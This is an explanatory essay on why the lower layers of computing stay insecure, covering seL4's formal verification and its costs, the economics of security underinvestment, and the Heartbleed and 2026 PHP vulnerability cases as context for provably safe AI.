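# Why basic computing infrastructure stays insecure, and what that means for provably safe AI

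## The layers of a computer system and what it takes to prove one correct

A web page or banking app runs on top of shared libraries, an operating system, firmware and a processor. Engineers call all the layers a program depends on, from the chip up to the application, the stack. Almost everything people do with computers depends on the lower layers, those beneath the application, and these layers contain many flaws. Mainstream operating systems alone have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults.

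In 2009 a group in Australia proved mathematically that the core of a small operating system does what its specification requires, and it has kept the proof up to date since. Nearly all computers still run on lower layers that nobody has proved correct. Some people blame market failure, others think the spending is about right given what security costs, and others point to old designs that everyone would have to abandon together. The reason matters for proposals for provably safe AI, in which developers would deploy an AI system only with a checked proof that it keeps to a stated safety specification. Such a proof relies on the underlying machine computing what the mathematics describes.

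### One web request, from application to chip

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the page that lists her past orders. Her browser sends a request to a server that the shop rents from a cloud company. The top layer of software on that server is the shop's own application, which looks up the orders and builds the page. The shop's programmers wrote it, and the shop pays them out of its sales.

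They wrote it in a language such as Python or JavaScript, so it needs a language runtime, a program that executes the code and manages its memory. Volunteers and company engineers maintain the main Python runtime under a non-profit foundation, while Google pays for most of the work on V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Both runtimes are mostly C or C++, which a compiler translates into machine instructions, so the compiler has to work correctly too. The application also calls libraries, which are ready-made code for common tasks. One of them, often OpenSSL, decrypts the customer's request and encrypts the reply. Many libraries are the work of a few volunteers or a small foundation, and the shop downloads them for free.

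This code reaches the network card and the disk only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs isolated from each other. Most servers run the Linux kernel, which is free to use. Companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat employ many of its developers because their own products depend on it. Microsoft funds the Windows kernel from product sales.

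In a cloud data centre, a hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, so the shop's server may share a processor with a stranger's. Cloud companies write their own hypervisors or adapt free ones, as Amazon does with KVM, a part of Linux, and they recover the cost through the rent. The next layer down is the firmware, code stored on the circuit board and its devices, which starts the memory and disks and loads the software above. Specialist suppliers sell much of it to the makers of boards and servers. The chip is the bottom layer. Intel and AMD design their own processors, Arm licenses designs to other firms, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC produce many of them. The price a cloud company pays for a machine includes both the firmware and the chip.

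So the shop knowingly pays for the application. Its rent also covers the hypervisor, the firmware and the chip, but doesn't itemise them. The shop pays nothing for the kernel or most of the libraries.

An attacker can enter at any of these levels. Payne (2016), in *Security at Different Layers of Abstractions*, describes applications as often the easiest target, because they run on so many kinds of device, and hardware attacks as the most advanced. Attackers gain more at lower levels. Malicious code with the operating system's level of access can read every application's data, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. Payne judged that only nation states could afford to attack or defend hardware, and he generally advised assuming that the hardware is secure.

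### Vulnerabilities and memory safety

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner did not allow. Many of them are small. This function in C contains one:

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
}
```

The function reserves 16 bytes of memory, named `buf`, and copies a name into them. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, and `strcpy` copies until it reaches that byte without checking whether the text fits. A 15-letter name and its zero byte fill `buf` exactly. A 60-letter name causes a buffer overflow, in which the copy runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever is next in memory. On many machines that includes the return address, where the processor will continue once `greet` has finished. An attacker who chooses the letters carefully can therefore control what the machine does next. Compilers and operating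 systems now add defences that make buffer overflows harder to exploit, but attackers have found ways around many of them.

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it has no right to. C and C++ do not enforce this, while Java, Python and Rust largely do, by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or by stopping the program when an access falls outside its bounds. Reading too far can do as much damage as writing too far. In the Heartbleed flaw, which Payne gives as an example of an application-level attack, a client sent OpenSSL a short message but declared it to be long, and the server sent back private data stored after the message in memory. These errors can also cause damage without an attacker. According to the security firm CrowdStrike's own report on the July 2024 computer outage, quoted by Ng in *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, its software expected 20 input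 fields, an update supplied 21, and the resulting out-of-bounds read crashed the machines.

### Specifications, proofs and the trusted computing base

A tester would run `greet` on a few dozen names and might never try a long one. Formal verification covers every name. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its written specification, under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, such as "for every name, `greet` writes only to the 16 bytes of `buf`". That statement is false, so it can't be proved, but a version of `greet` that first checks the length of the name can be proved to meet the specification in a few lines.

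Proofs of this kind often use Hoare triples, written {P} f {Q}, which mean that if condition P holds before the code f runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For larger programs, people write the proof by hand in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, which confines the checking to a small core of code so that a mistake elsewhere in the tool cannot make it accept an invalid proof.

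The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that no customer of the shop can see another customer's orders, it includes the application's access check, the runtime, several libraries, the kernel, the hypervisor, the firmware and the chip. Proving the access check correct removes only that check from the list.

### What the developers of seL4 proved

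seL4 is the best-studied case of a verified lower layer. It is a microkernel, a kernel from which the designers have removed everything that can run elsewhere. The reason for removing so much is that the kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the system from its faults. File systems, network code and device drivers all run outside seL4 as ordinary programs. What remains is a means of running threads, of dividing memory, of passing messages and of controlling access. For access control seL4 uses capabilities, tokens that combine a reference to an object with a set of rights over it, and a program without the right token cannot touch the object. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the early version. Heiser, one of the developers, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines in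 2026.

The central theorem concerns functional correctness, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, set it out in full. The team described the kernel at several levels. An abstract specification states what each system call does, with no account of how. An executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. Below that comes the C code. The team then proved refinement between neighbouring levels, meaning that everything the lower level can do is something the upper level permits. If B(X) stands for the set of possible behaviours of X, the theorem reads:

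B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

Any Hoare triple that holds for the short abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code. So under the proof's assumptions, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or have a buffer overflow, whatever arguments a hostile program passes to it. A later proof extended the chain from the C code to the binary that the processor runs. This removed the compiler from the trusted computing base, although the later proof relies on a separate set of automated tools.

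Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true through every operation of the kernel. One example is that each link in a list has a matching link back. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Student projects and an early port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered 144 more. In one of these, the interrupt controller used 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but a single check in the code tested for zero.

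A system proved correct in this sense can still be insecure, because its specification may permit something harmful. Klein, Murray and colleagues give two examples from seL4 in *Provable Security*. They compared the specification with ordinary access control rules and found that a program with read-only rights over a thread could obtain read-write rights, and that another supposedly read-only right allowed a change of state. The correctness proof still held because the error was in the specification. The team simplified the interface and repaired the proof in less than a person-week.

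The developers then proved security properties directly. They start from a policy, a graph of the authority each component has over each other component. A state of the system conforms to the policy if no component holds more authority than the policy grants. The first result, authority confinement, is that when the kernel moves from a conforming state to a new state, the new state also conforms. The second, integrity, is that the only differences between the two states are changes the policy authorises for the component then running. Because each new state conforms, both results apply again at the next step, so an untrusted program can never alter memory that the policy withholds from it, no matter what code it runs. Both results require a sensible policy, in which, for instance, no untrusted component controls another component and no component has the right to hand its capabilities across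 a boundary.

Confidentiality was harder to state because reading data doesn't change it. The team's definition compares two runs of the kernel. The runs start from states that look the same to component P, and to the running component if it is allowed to send information to P, but that may differ anywhere else. The kernel takes one step from each state, and if the results still look the same to P, nothing has leaked to it. The team had to change the kernel's scheduler for the proof, because its choice of what to run next could have carried information from one component to another. The new scheduler cycles through isolated groups in a fixed order.

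### What lies outside the proof

The theorems depend on assumptions, mostly about the layers below the kernel. The first proofs left out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its starting state, and the seL4 project's own list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, still gives that figure. If the boot code leaves the machine in a wrong state, the theorems do not apply to what follows. The developers also assume that the handwritten assembly code and the operations that manage the processor's caches and address tables are correct.

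The proofs also assume that the hardware is correct. Klein and colleagues say that the list of known errors is often among the longer sections of a processor's manual. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if a chip misbehaves. He adds that physical interference can cause this, as can Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one part of a memory chip by rapidly and repeatedly accessing another part.

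Devices are a separate problem. Network cards and disks commonly write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The tables a kernel uses to separate programs do not constrain these writes, so a faulty or malicious device could overwrite the kernel itself. The security proofs assume that DMA is off, although many real systems need it for speed. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can limit which memory a device reaches, and seL4's developers use one when they run drivers borrowed from Linux, but the IOMMU then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

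The confidentiality theorem has further gaps. The formal model does not include time, so the theorem does not rule out timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. The theorem also requires the system to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers must keep checking their devices for new data. According to Heiser, as of March 2026 the proofs applied only to a kernel running on a single processor core. He expected the version with stricter control of processor time to be verified in 2027.

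The software above the kernel matters too. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that the trusted computing base of a real system is much larger than its microkernel. It also describes a class of system for which isolation by the kernel is nearly enough, because the security goal is to keep a weak component away from a critical one. Its main example is an unmanned helicopter in a US military programme. Isolation by the kernel does much less to secure the online shop, where the application itself must decide who sees which order.

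### What it cost

Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years, the work of one person for one year:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proofs for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Link from C code to binary | 2 |
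| Model of system configurations, with proof | 2 |

The first three rows add up to 22.7 person-years, which the paper converts to $362 per line of code, or a little over $3 million for 8,700 lines. This is very probably the source of the $350 to $400 a line that one participant in an online forum debate gave as the cost of seL4. The participant may have got it from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team that rounds the cost to "less than $400". According to the post, its figure excludes one-off investment in tools and proof libraries. The 2014 paper contradicts this, since its 22.7 person-years include the nine spent on tools. Without those nine, the same cost per person-year would give about $220 a line. With every row of the table, some 31 person-years, it would give nearly $500. An older total of 25 person-years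 also circulates, but Toby Murray (2015), a member of the team, wrote on the project's mailing list that the 2014 paper should replace it.

All these numbers come from seL4's developers, and the paper describes those for the correctness proof as rough, conservative estimates. They are still the best available. The developers think they could verify a similar new kernel for $127 a line because they have already built the tools. They cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard that requires less proof than seL4 has. But according to the blog post, Pistachio, an unverified kernel from the same family, cost a third to a half as much as seL4, not counting the later work of finding bugs.

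Larger programs cost more per line to verify because, as Heiser notes, verification effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. Changing the kernel after the first proof also requires more proof work. One new system call took a day to design and build and up to a week of proof work. A large change that touched many parts of the kernel took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify again.

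Governments have paid for much of this. The Australian government funded the institute where the team did the original work, and Heiser lists the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US defence research agency DARPA and a German federal agency among the current funders of verification. The members of a foundation support the kernel's maintenance, but any company may use the kernel and its proofs without contributing.

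### Four economic terms and two claims

Economists have names for the situations in which a useful thing may attract too little private money.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a firm sells a router with weak firmware and criminals use it to attack a hospital, the hospital bears a loss that neither the seller nor the buyer took into account.

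A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to keep from people who do not pay. A free library such as OpenSSL comes close, since anyone may download it and one more copy costs almost nothing.

Free riding means using a shared good without paying for its upkeep. Every firm that relies on a software library gains when someone fixes it, but each saves money if another firm pays for the fix.

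Hidden quality is quality that buyers cannot observe before they buy, and often not afterwards either. If two products look alike and only one is secure, buyers have no reason to pay more for the secure one, so its maker cannot recover the extra cost of securing it.

These ideas support the claim that markets underfund the lower layers, meaning that firms and users spend less on the correctness of chips, firmware, kernels and libraries than it would be worth to them collectively. A separate claim is that fixing one of these layers yields little while the others stay weak, because attackers move to whichever layer is still open. But if that is right, a firm that declines to pay for a single secure layer may be judging its value correctly, and the market's failure, if there is one, is that nobody pays for all the layers at once.

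## The case that markets underpay for correctness in shared layers

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought economics into the study of computer security with his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that many systems fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the resulting losses. Most engineers at the time blamed insecurity on a shortage of technical tools such as better encryption. Five years later, in *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore reviewed the research that had followed and judged that bad incentives cause failures at least as often as bad design does.

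A chip maker, a software company and an online shop can each spend what makes financial sense for itself and still leave undone a repair that would save them all money. Several mechanisms contribute to this, and removing one leaves the others in place. For example, buyers can't tell which product is secure, and even if they could, they would still ignore the harm that an insecure one does to strangers.

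### Losses that fall on other people

The best-known evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank whose customer disputed a withdrawal had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with claiming that their system was secure and that customers who complained must be mistaken or lying. Although British banks were liable for less, Anderson and Moore report that they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. They attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously, so they grew lazy, which allowed fraud to spread.

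The comparison covers only two countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, and the review gives no figures for it. The British banks spent more on security and got less for it, so low spending doesn't explain their worse results. If the explanation is right, the size of a security budget matters less than whether the people who spend it lose anything when security fails.

In 2000, the economist Hal Varian noticed a similar problem with antivirus software. A consumer might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk. But a typical virus of the time used the infected computer to flood a large company's website with traffic, and he had little reason to spend that money protecting a company like Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare people who connect insecure machines to the internet with drivers who add to traffic jams and air pollution.

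In the lower layers, several contracts may separate the supplier from the person who suffers the loss. Suppose a firmware flaw exposes the order histories of the online shop described earlier. The customers lose their privacy, the shop loses some of its customers, and the cloud company may have to refund some rent, but the firmware supplier was paid for its code years ago. Legal theorists hold that liability should rest with whoever can best manage a risk, which here would often be the supplier.

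### Buyers who cannot see quality

Customers can punish careless suppliers by shopping elsewhere only if they know which suppliers are careless. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good products from bad, the good ones can disappear from the market. In his example, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so buyers will offer no more than that. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain. Buyers realise this, and the price falls to about $1,000. Some people would have paid $2,000 for a good car, but they can't buy one.

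Anderson and Moore argue that the software market resembles Akerlof's market for used cars. Vendors can claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and so won't pay extra. Unlike Akerlof's car dealers, many software vendors don't know how secure their own product is, so even an honest vendor has little to disclose. A security specialist made a similar point in an online forum debate about whether better-secured software would reduce the danger from AI. He argued that buyers see competing products that all claim excellent security, and that even expert evaluators with the full source code struggle to rank them.

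Certificates give buyers limited help because, as Anderson pointed out in 2001, the vendor usually pays for the evaluation and can shop around for a lenient evaluator. A machine-checked proof would be a better label because buyers could run the checker themselves. They would still need to understand the specification, which can contain errors. The specification of seL4 at first permitted two violations of its own access rules.

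Researchers have also proposed an open market for newly discovered vulnerabilities as a way to reveal a product's hidden quality, since the going rate would indicate how hard the product is to break. Two firms were already buying vulnerabilities in 2006, but they did not publish their prices. They also had a motive to leak the vulnerabilities, because attacks on non-subscribers would make a subscription more valuable.

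Insurers could reward security by charging safer firms less, but shared layers make this difficult. A flaw in a common operating system can hit every policyholder at once, while most of a fire insurer's customers are unlikely to have fires on the same day. Insurers therefore have to charge more for cyber insurance, and in 2006 few firms bought it. The market has since grown a lot, but insurers still worry about many policyholders making claims at the same time.

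Buyers do pay for security in some markets. Another participant in the forum debate had bought an iPhone largely because of Apple's claims about security, and thought cheap connected appliances were the worst products for security. Apple sells the phone, the operating system and a chip of its own design under one name, so careful work on any of them improves its reputation. Few phone or server buyers could name their firmware supplier, so that supplier's reputation gains much less from careful work.

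### Shipping first and pleasing other developers

Software buyers also reward speed. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, partly because other companies write more programs for it. This effect, called a network externality, tends to make an early lead grow. A vendor can usually fix a flawed product after release, but if it spends an extra six months on testing first, it may lose the market for good. Anderson and Moore call "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a perfectly rational attitude in many markets.

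A vendor building a platform also has to attract complementers, the companies whose products make the platform worth buying, such as application developers for an operating system. Security often makes those developers' work harder, for example by requiring their programs to request permission before opening a file. Windows 95 let any program change any file on the computer, which was convenient for developers but also helped viruses. Anderson and Moore observe that vendors commonly neglect security while they are winning a market, then add too much of it once they have won, in order to lock their customers in.

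One participant in the forum debate argued that, under these pressures, a team that writes secure code has to deliver the same functions next quarter at a lower cost than a team that ignores security. Each incremental change has to pass that test separately, and being able to write secure code, or to save money in the long run, is not enough. The firm also bears all the costs of security, but much of the cost of insecurity falls on other people.

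Two hypothetical examples show how the test leads firms to reject good investments. Suppose a change costs a firm $100,000 and prevents $300,000 in losses, of which only $50,000 would have been the firm's own. Everyone together would gain $200,000, but the firm would lose $50,000, so it does not make the change. Now suppose a firm could replace an unsafe component in ten steps of $100,000 each, and would save itself $3 million once it finished the last step. The whole project would net the firm $2 million, but a manager who judges the first step by what it will earn next quarter would not start, because the savings come only at the end.

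Another participant guessed that a company trying to make a real difference in security would need at least twice the time and money to reach a first saleable product, partly because it could not simply reuse existing unverified code. He offered no data, but seL4 cost two to three times as much as an unverified kernel from the same family, which is in line with his guess.

The test exaggerates how short-sighted firms are. Chip manufacturers spend years and billions of dollars on a factory before it earns anything. They can do so because they will collect the revenue themselves. This suggests that who receives the benefit of secure code is a bigger obstacle than how long the benefit takes to arrive.

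### Licences that leave the loss with the user

Software licences usually prevent customers from suing the supplier for their losses. They commonly provide the program "as is", without a warranty, and exclude or limit damages. Vendors "have succeeded in dumping most software risks", according to Anderson and Moore, who consider this far from the best result for society.

They do not think reversing the rule would be easy either. If the law put all software risk on vendors, they write, Microsoft probably could not buy insurance, again because one flaw can harm so many customers at once.

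Free software also depends partly on disclaimers of liability, because a volunteer who had to compensate every bank that downloaded his library would stop publishing it. Companies that build free libraries into products they sell, however, have revenue to pay for checks.

### Free riding on open-source code

Suppose that 1,000 firms use the same free library, and that flaws in it cost each of them $20,000 a year. A team costing $2 million a year could fix the flaws. The firms together would avoid losses of $20 million, ten times what the team costs. The decision looks different to a single firm:

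| Who pays for the team | Cost to one firm | Losses it avoids | Net result for that firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| This firm alone | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | −$1,980,000 |
| All 1,000 firms equally | $2,000 | $20,000 | +$18,000 |
| The other 999 firms | $0 | $20,000 | +$20,000 |

No firm gains enough to pay for the team alone. Every firm would be better off if all paid, but each would be better off still if only the others paid. If partial funding fixes part of the problem, each dollar spent on the team prevents ten dollars of losses, but only one cent of that saving goes to the firm that gave the dollar. Because the library is free to copy, its developers cannot withhold the repaired version from firms that refuse to contribute.

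The firms might solve this with a contract in which each promises to pay $2,000 if all the others do. That may be practical for ten firms. But if there are 1,000 firms in many countries, and some don't know they use the library, somebody would have to find and persuade them all, and that work is itself a public good.

The example assumes that all firms are equally exposed. If one firm lost $3 million a year to the flaws, it would pay for the team alone and still come out $1 million ahead, and the others would get the repairs for free. The same thing happens in a model by Varian, which Anderson and Moore summarise. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the rest free ride. This fits Google's funding of the V8 JavaScript engine and large companies' funding of the Linux kernel. The model predicts that neglect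 will be worst where a layer has many users but none depends on it enough to pay alone. Even a large firm will stop spending once the next repair costs more than it is worth to that firm, however much it would be worth to everyone else.

Security sometimes depends on the weakest effort rather than the sum of everyone's efforts. Anderson and Moore give the example of a medieval city where each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city's safety in a siege depends on the laziest family. Writing code is similar, because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. Testing is closer to a sum, because every tester may find something. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. But users of a free library can free ride on testing more easily than on other work.

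### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL, the free encryption library, is close to a textbook example. By 2014, the web servers Apache and nginx ran about two-thirds of active websites, and both normally relied on OpenSSL. In 2012, OpenSSL had added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that their connection is still open. A German doctoral student wrote the feature and one of OpenSSL's few regular developers reviewed it, but neither noticed that it lacked a length check. This omission let attackers read a server's private data.

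A Google engineer and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the mistake independently, and the project announced it on 7 April 2014. Codenomicon named it Heartbleed. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Within days, an attacker used the flaw to steal social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. The theft affected about 900 taxpayers, who had no say in which encryption library the agency used.

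Steve Marquess, who ran the business side of the OpenSSL foundation, described its finances a few days later in a blog post, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*. Donations usually came to about $2,000 a year, the same as one firm's share of the cost in the worked example. The foundation earned more from support contracts and commissioned work, but never more than $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least half a dozen. He wrote that overworked volunteers had missed a bug, and he wondered why that hadn't happened more often.

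The companies that paid OpenSSL's developers mostly wanted work for their own needs, such as a new feature or help with a US government certification. A thorough review of the old code would have helped every user, so no single company had much reason to pay for one.

Marquess was asking for money when he wrote this, and lack of money was not the only problem. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system started their own version of the library that month because they thought the code was in poor shape. They complained, among other things, that OpenSSL managed memory in its own way, which bypassed protections built into the operating system. Google had paid for one of the two searches that found Heartbleed, and large technology companies soon set up a fund for OpenSSL and similar projects.

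### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Twelve years later PHP, another shared layer, failed in a similar way. PHP is a free programming language for building websites. Its engine, which runs PHP programs, is written in C, and WordPress, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia depend on it. In 2021 PHP contributor Joe Watkins warned that the project might lose the expertise to continue at its current pace if as few as two people left.

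One of the two, Nikita Popov, decided that year to spend much less time on PHP. Ten companies that relied on the language then created the PHP Foundation, according to FOSS Force's *Why PHP Is Getting a Foundation and Why That Matters* (2021). The founders hoped to raise $300,000 a year in donations, and Popov's employer, JetBrains, was to add $100,000, according to Tweakers' *Kernontwikkeling van PHP wordt in toekomst door PHP Foundation uitgevoerd*. Matt Mullenweg, whose company Automattic sponsors WordPress, supported the foundation and said in ITPro Today's *PHP Foundation Breathes New Resources into Open Source Language* that users should give back to "avoid the tragedy of the commons".

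In 2024, PHP's first outside security audit in several years revealed one of the weaknesses behind the later attacks. When a request uses up its memory, PHP's engine abandons its current task and jumps straight to its clean-up code. If the engine was building a data structure, the clean-up code treats the unfinished structure as complete and acts on whatever bytes are there. A related flaw is that after a fatal error, the engine can keep a reference to memory it has already released, and a later visitor's request may then use that memory.

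An attacker can exploit these errors to run his own code on the server by carefully choosing the contents of a request. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that a single request can be enough, without a login and before any of the website's own code runs. A shop whose own application had no flaws would have been just as exposed. The attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), but many servers run identical copies.

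The developers did not fix the weakness in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation's explanation at length. Each remedy would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many third-party extensions, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The makers of those extensions are PHP's complementers, and the need to keep their products working delayed the repair. The security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. Few developers understood the engine well enough to help, and nobody knew of a way to exploit the weakness. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

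On 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request, a small Californian security firm called Calif began to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools. By 11 August one of its researchers had found an exploitable vulnerability, according to the timeline in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one critical flaw, and says that Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently discovered and reported both flaws. People had found one of the weaknesses two years earlier, and researchers with AI tools worked out how to attack it. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes Wiz's view that doing this without such tools was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve".

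Wiz describes the underlying flaws as decades old. The vulnerable releases start with PHP 5.4, which came out in 2012. Many reports said PHP runs 70% of all websites, but Scribner (2026) notes in *Black October* that the figure refers only to websites whose server-side language is known.

The developers planned to release the repaired versions on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and they released them a day early. The FBI advised operators to take websites offline if they could not update them immediately, and the Finnish government's site was only partly available that day, according to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of sites, by Greig's count. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* repeats the Guardian's report that a minister told parliament 32 British government services had gone offline, largely as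 a precaution.

Far fewer reports describe actual break-ins. *What is PHP?* (Adam and Volz, 2026) reports that the risk-intelligence company Dataminr knew of no successful attack by the afternoon of 22 October. *PHP exploitation in full force* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed four days later that attackers were exploiting the flaws. It adds that Amazon had recorded attempts on its decoy servers as early as 17 October, before anyone had announced the problem. It also cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which found nearly a week after the release that 11.2 million PHP services reported a repaired version and 32.5 million a vulnerable one, while more than 60 million did not report a version. The count of vulnerable services is probably too high, because Linux distributors often repair PHP without changing its version number.

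The PHP Foundation, the organisation behind all this software, is tiny. Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters on 23 October that she was its only full-time employee. The foundation also had 14 contractors, most of them part-time, and an unpaid board, and it was funded by donations and grants. Barron calls PHP "incredibly under-funded" in the interview, which The Straits Times published as *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. The $400,000 a year that the founders hoped for in 2021 comes to less than one cent for each of the 43.7 million services whose version Censys could read.

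The PHP Foundation had appealed for money before the flaws became public. On 14 October, Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, wrote that the team consists of a few volunteers and Foundation-funded developers with limited time (*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). He urged businesses that depend on PHP to sponsor the Foundation. A grant had already paid for a separate team to check other software in the PHP ecosystem (PHP Foundation, *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, 2026).

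The case fits the free-rider argument well, but not perfectly. The Foundation has an interest in blaming a lack of money, yet it called the delay "a structural failure" and named the team's decision process as a cause alongside its lack of resources, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). More engineers could have tested the competing remedies sooner, but someone would still have had to decide whose extensions to break. And since nobody in 2024 could show how to attack the weakness, putting other work first was at least defensible.

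More money for the Foundation would also not have protected most of the exposed servers. *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions past the end of their support. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) cites a researcher at the security firm Detectify who put the share of websites on older versions at roughly half. The operators of these sites could have downloaded a newer version for free at any time in the past few years. Upgrading would have taken them some work and might have broken part of the site, while a break-in would also harm the visitors whose data the site holds.

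## The case that much insecurity is a reasonable economic choice

An operator who leaves an old version of PHP running may be making a sensible decision. Suppose the upgrade costs $5,000 in programmer time and lowers the yearly chance of a $50,000 break-in from 4% to 2%. It would save an average of $1,000 a year and take five years to pay for itself, and another upgrade would probably be due by then. The operator might do better to spend the $5,000 on a faster checkout page, which customers will notice.

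Some researchers think much of the insecurity in computing comes from sound choices like this one. In their view, buyers prefer features to security because features are worth more to them, and most breaches cost less than preventing them would have. A participant in the forum debate applied the argument to the whole stack, saying that giant firms could save millions a year with a convenient secure stack and its seller could earn billions, yet nobody seems to have come close to building one. Another participant replied that it would cost tens of millions of dollars a year for perhaps a decade, and that it would probably have to be open source to be secure enough. In that case the builder could not charge for most of the benefit, so the lack of such a stack would be weak evidence about its value.

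### Disasters that have not happened

Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* quotes the abstract of "Cybersecurity is not very important", an essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Odlyzko observes that breaches keep increasing, but that the world is doing remarkably well and has suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes people have long warned of. He expects society to keep managing with "chewing gum and baling wire", meaning improvised fixes adapted from the physical world.

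In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Odlyzko pointed out that experts have taught the standard precautions for decades, and that these would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He thinks organisations did not bother because security was not very important to them. Civilian businesses mostly face ordinary crime and mistakes. In *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, he adds that people can neither build secure systems nor live with them. For example, an assistant who approves a payment with her absent boss's password breaks a rule but keeps the business running.

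The lack of disasters is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if a giant failure had a 2% chance each year, there would be a 60% chance of getting through 25 years without one. Economic growth does show that society can bear the present losses, but reducing them might still be cheap.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar case about individual users in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that security experts treat users' time as free. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly, so users who ignore it are behaving rationally. The same reasoning can excuse the operator with the old version of PHP, unless a break-in would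 also take ten hours of each visitor's time.

### How much a firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. The expected loss is then vL. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). Each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no amount lowers it to zero. The firm's expected net benefit is

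[v − S(z, v)]L − z

One of the simplest functions they study is S = v/(az + 1), where a higher value of a means that money buys more protection. The net benefit is then

vL − vL/(az + 1) − z

It is greatest where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

vLa/(az + 1)² = 1, so az + 1 = √(vLa), and z* = (√(vLa) − 1)/a

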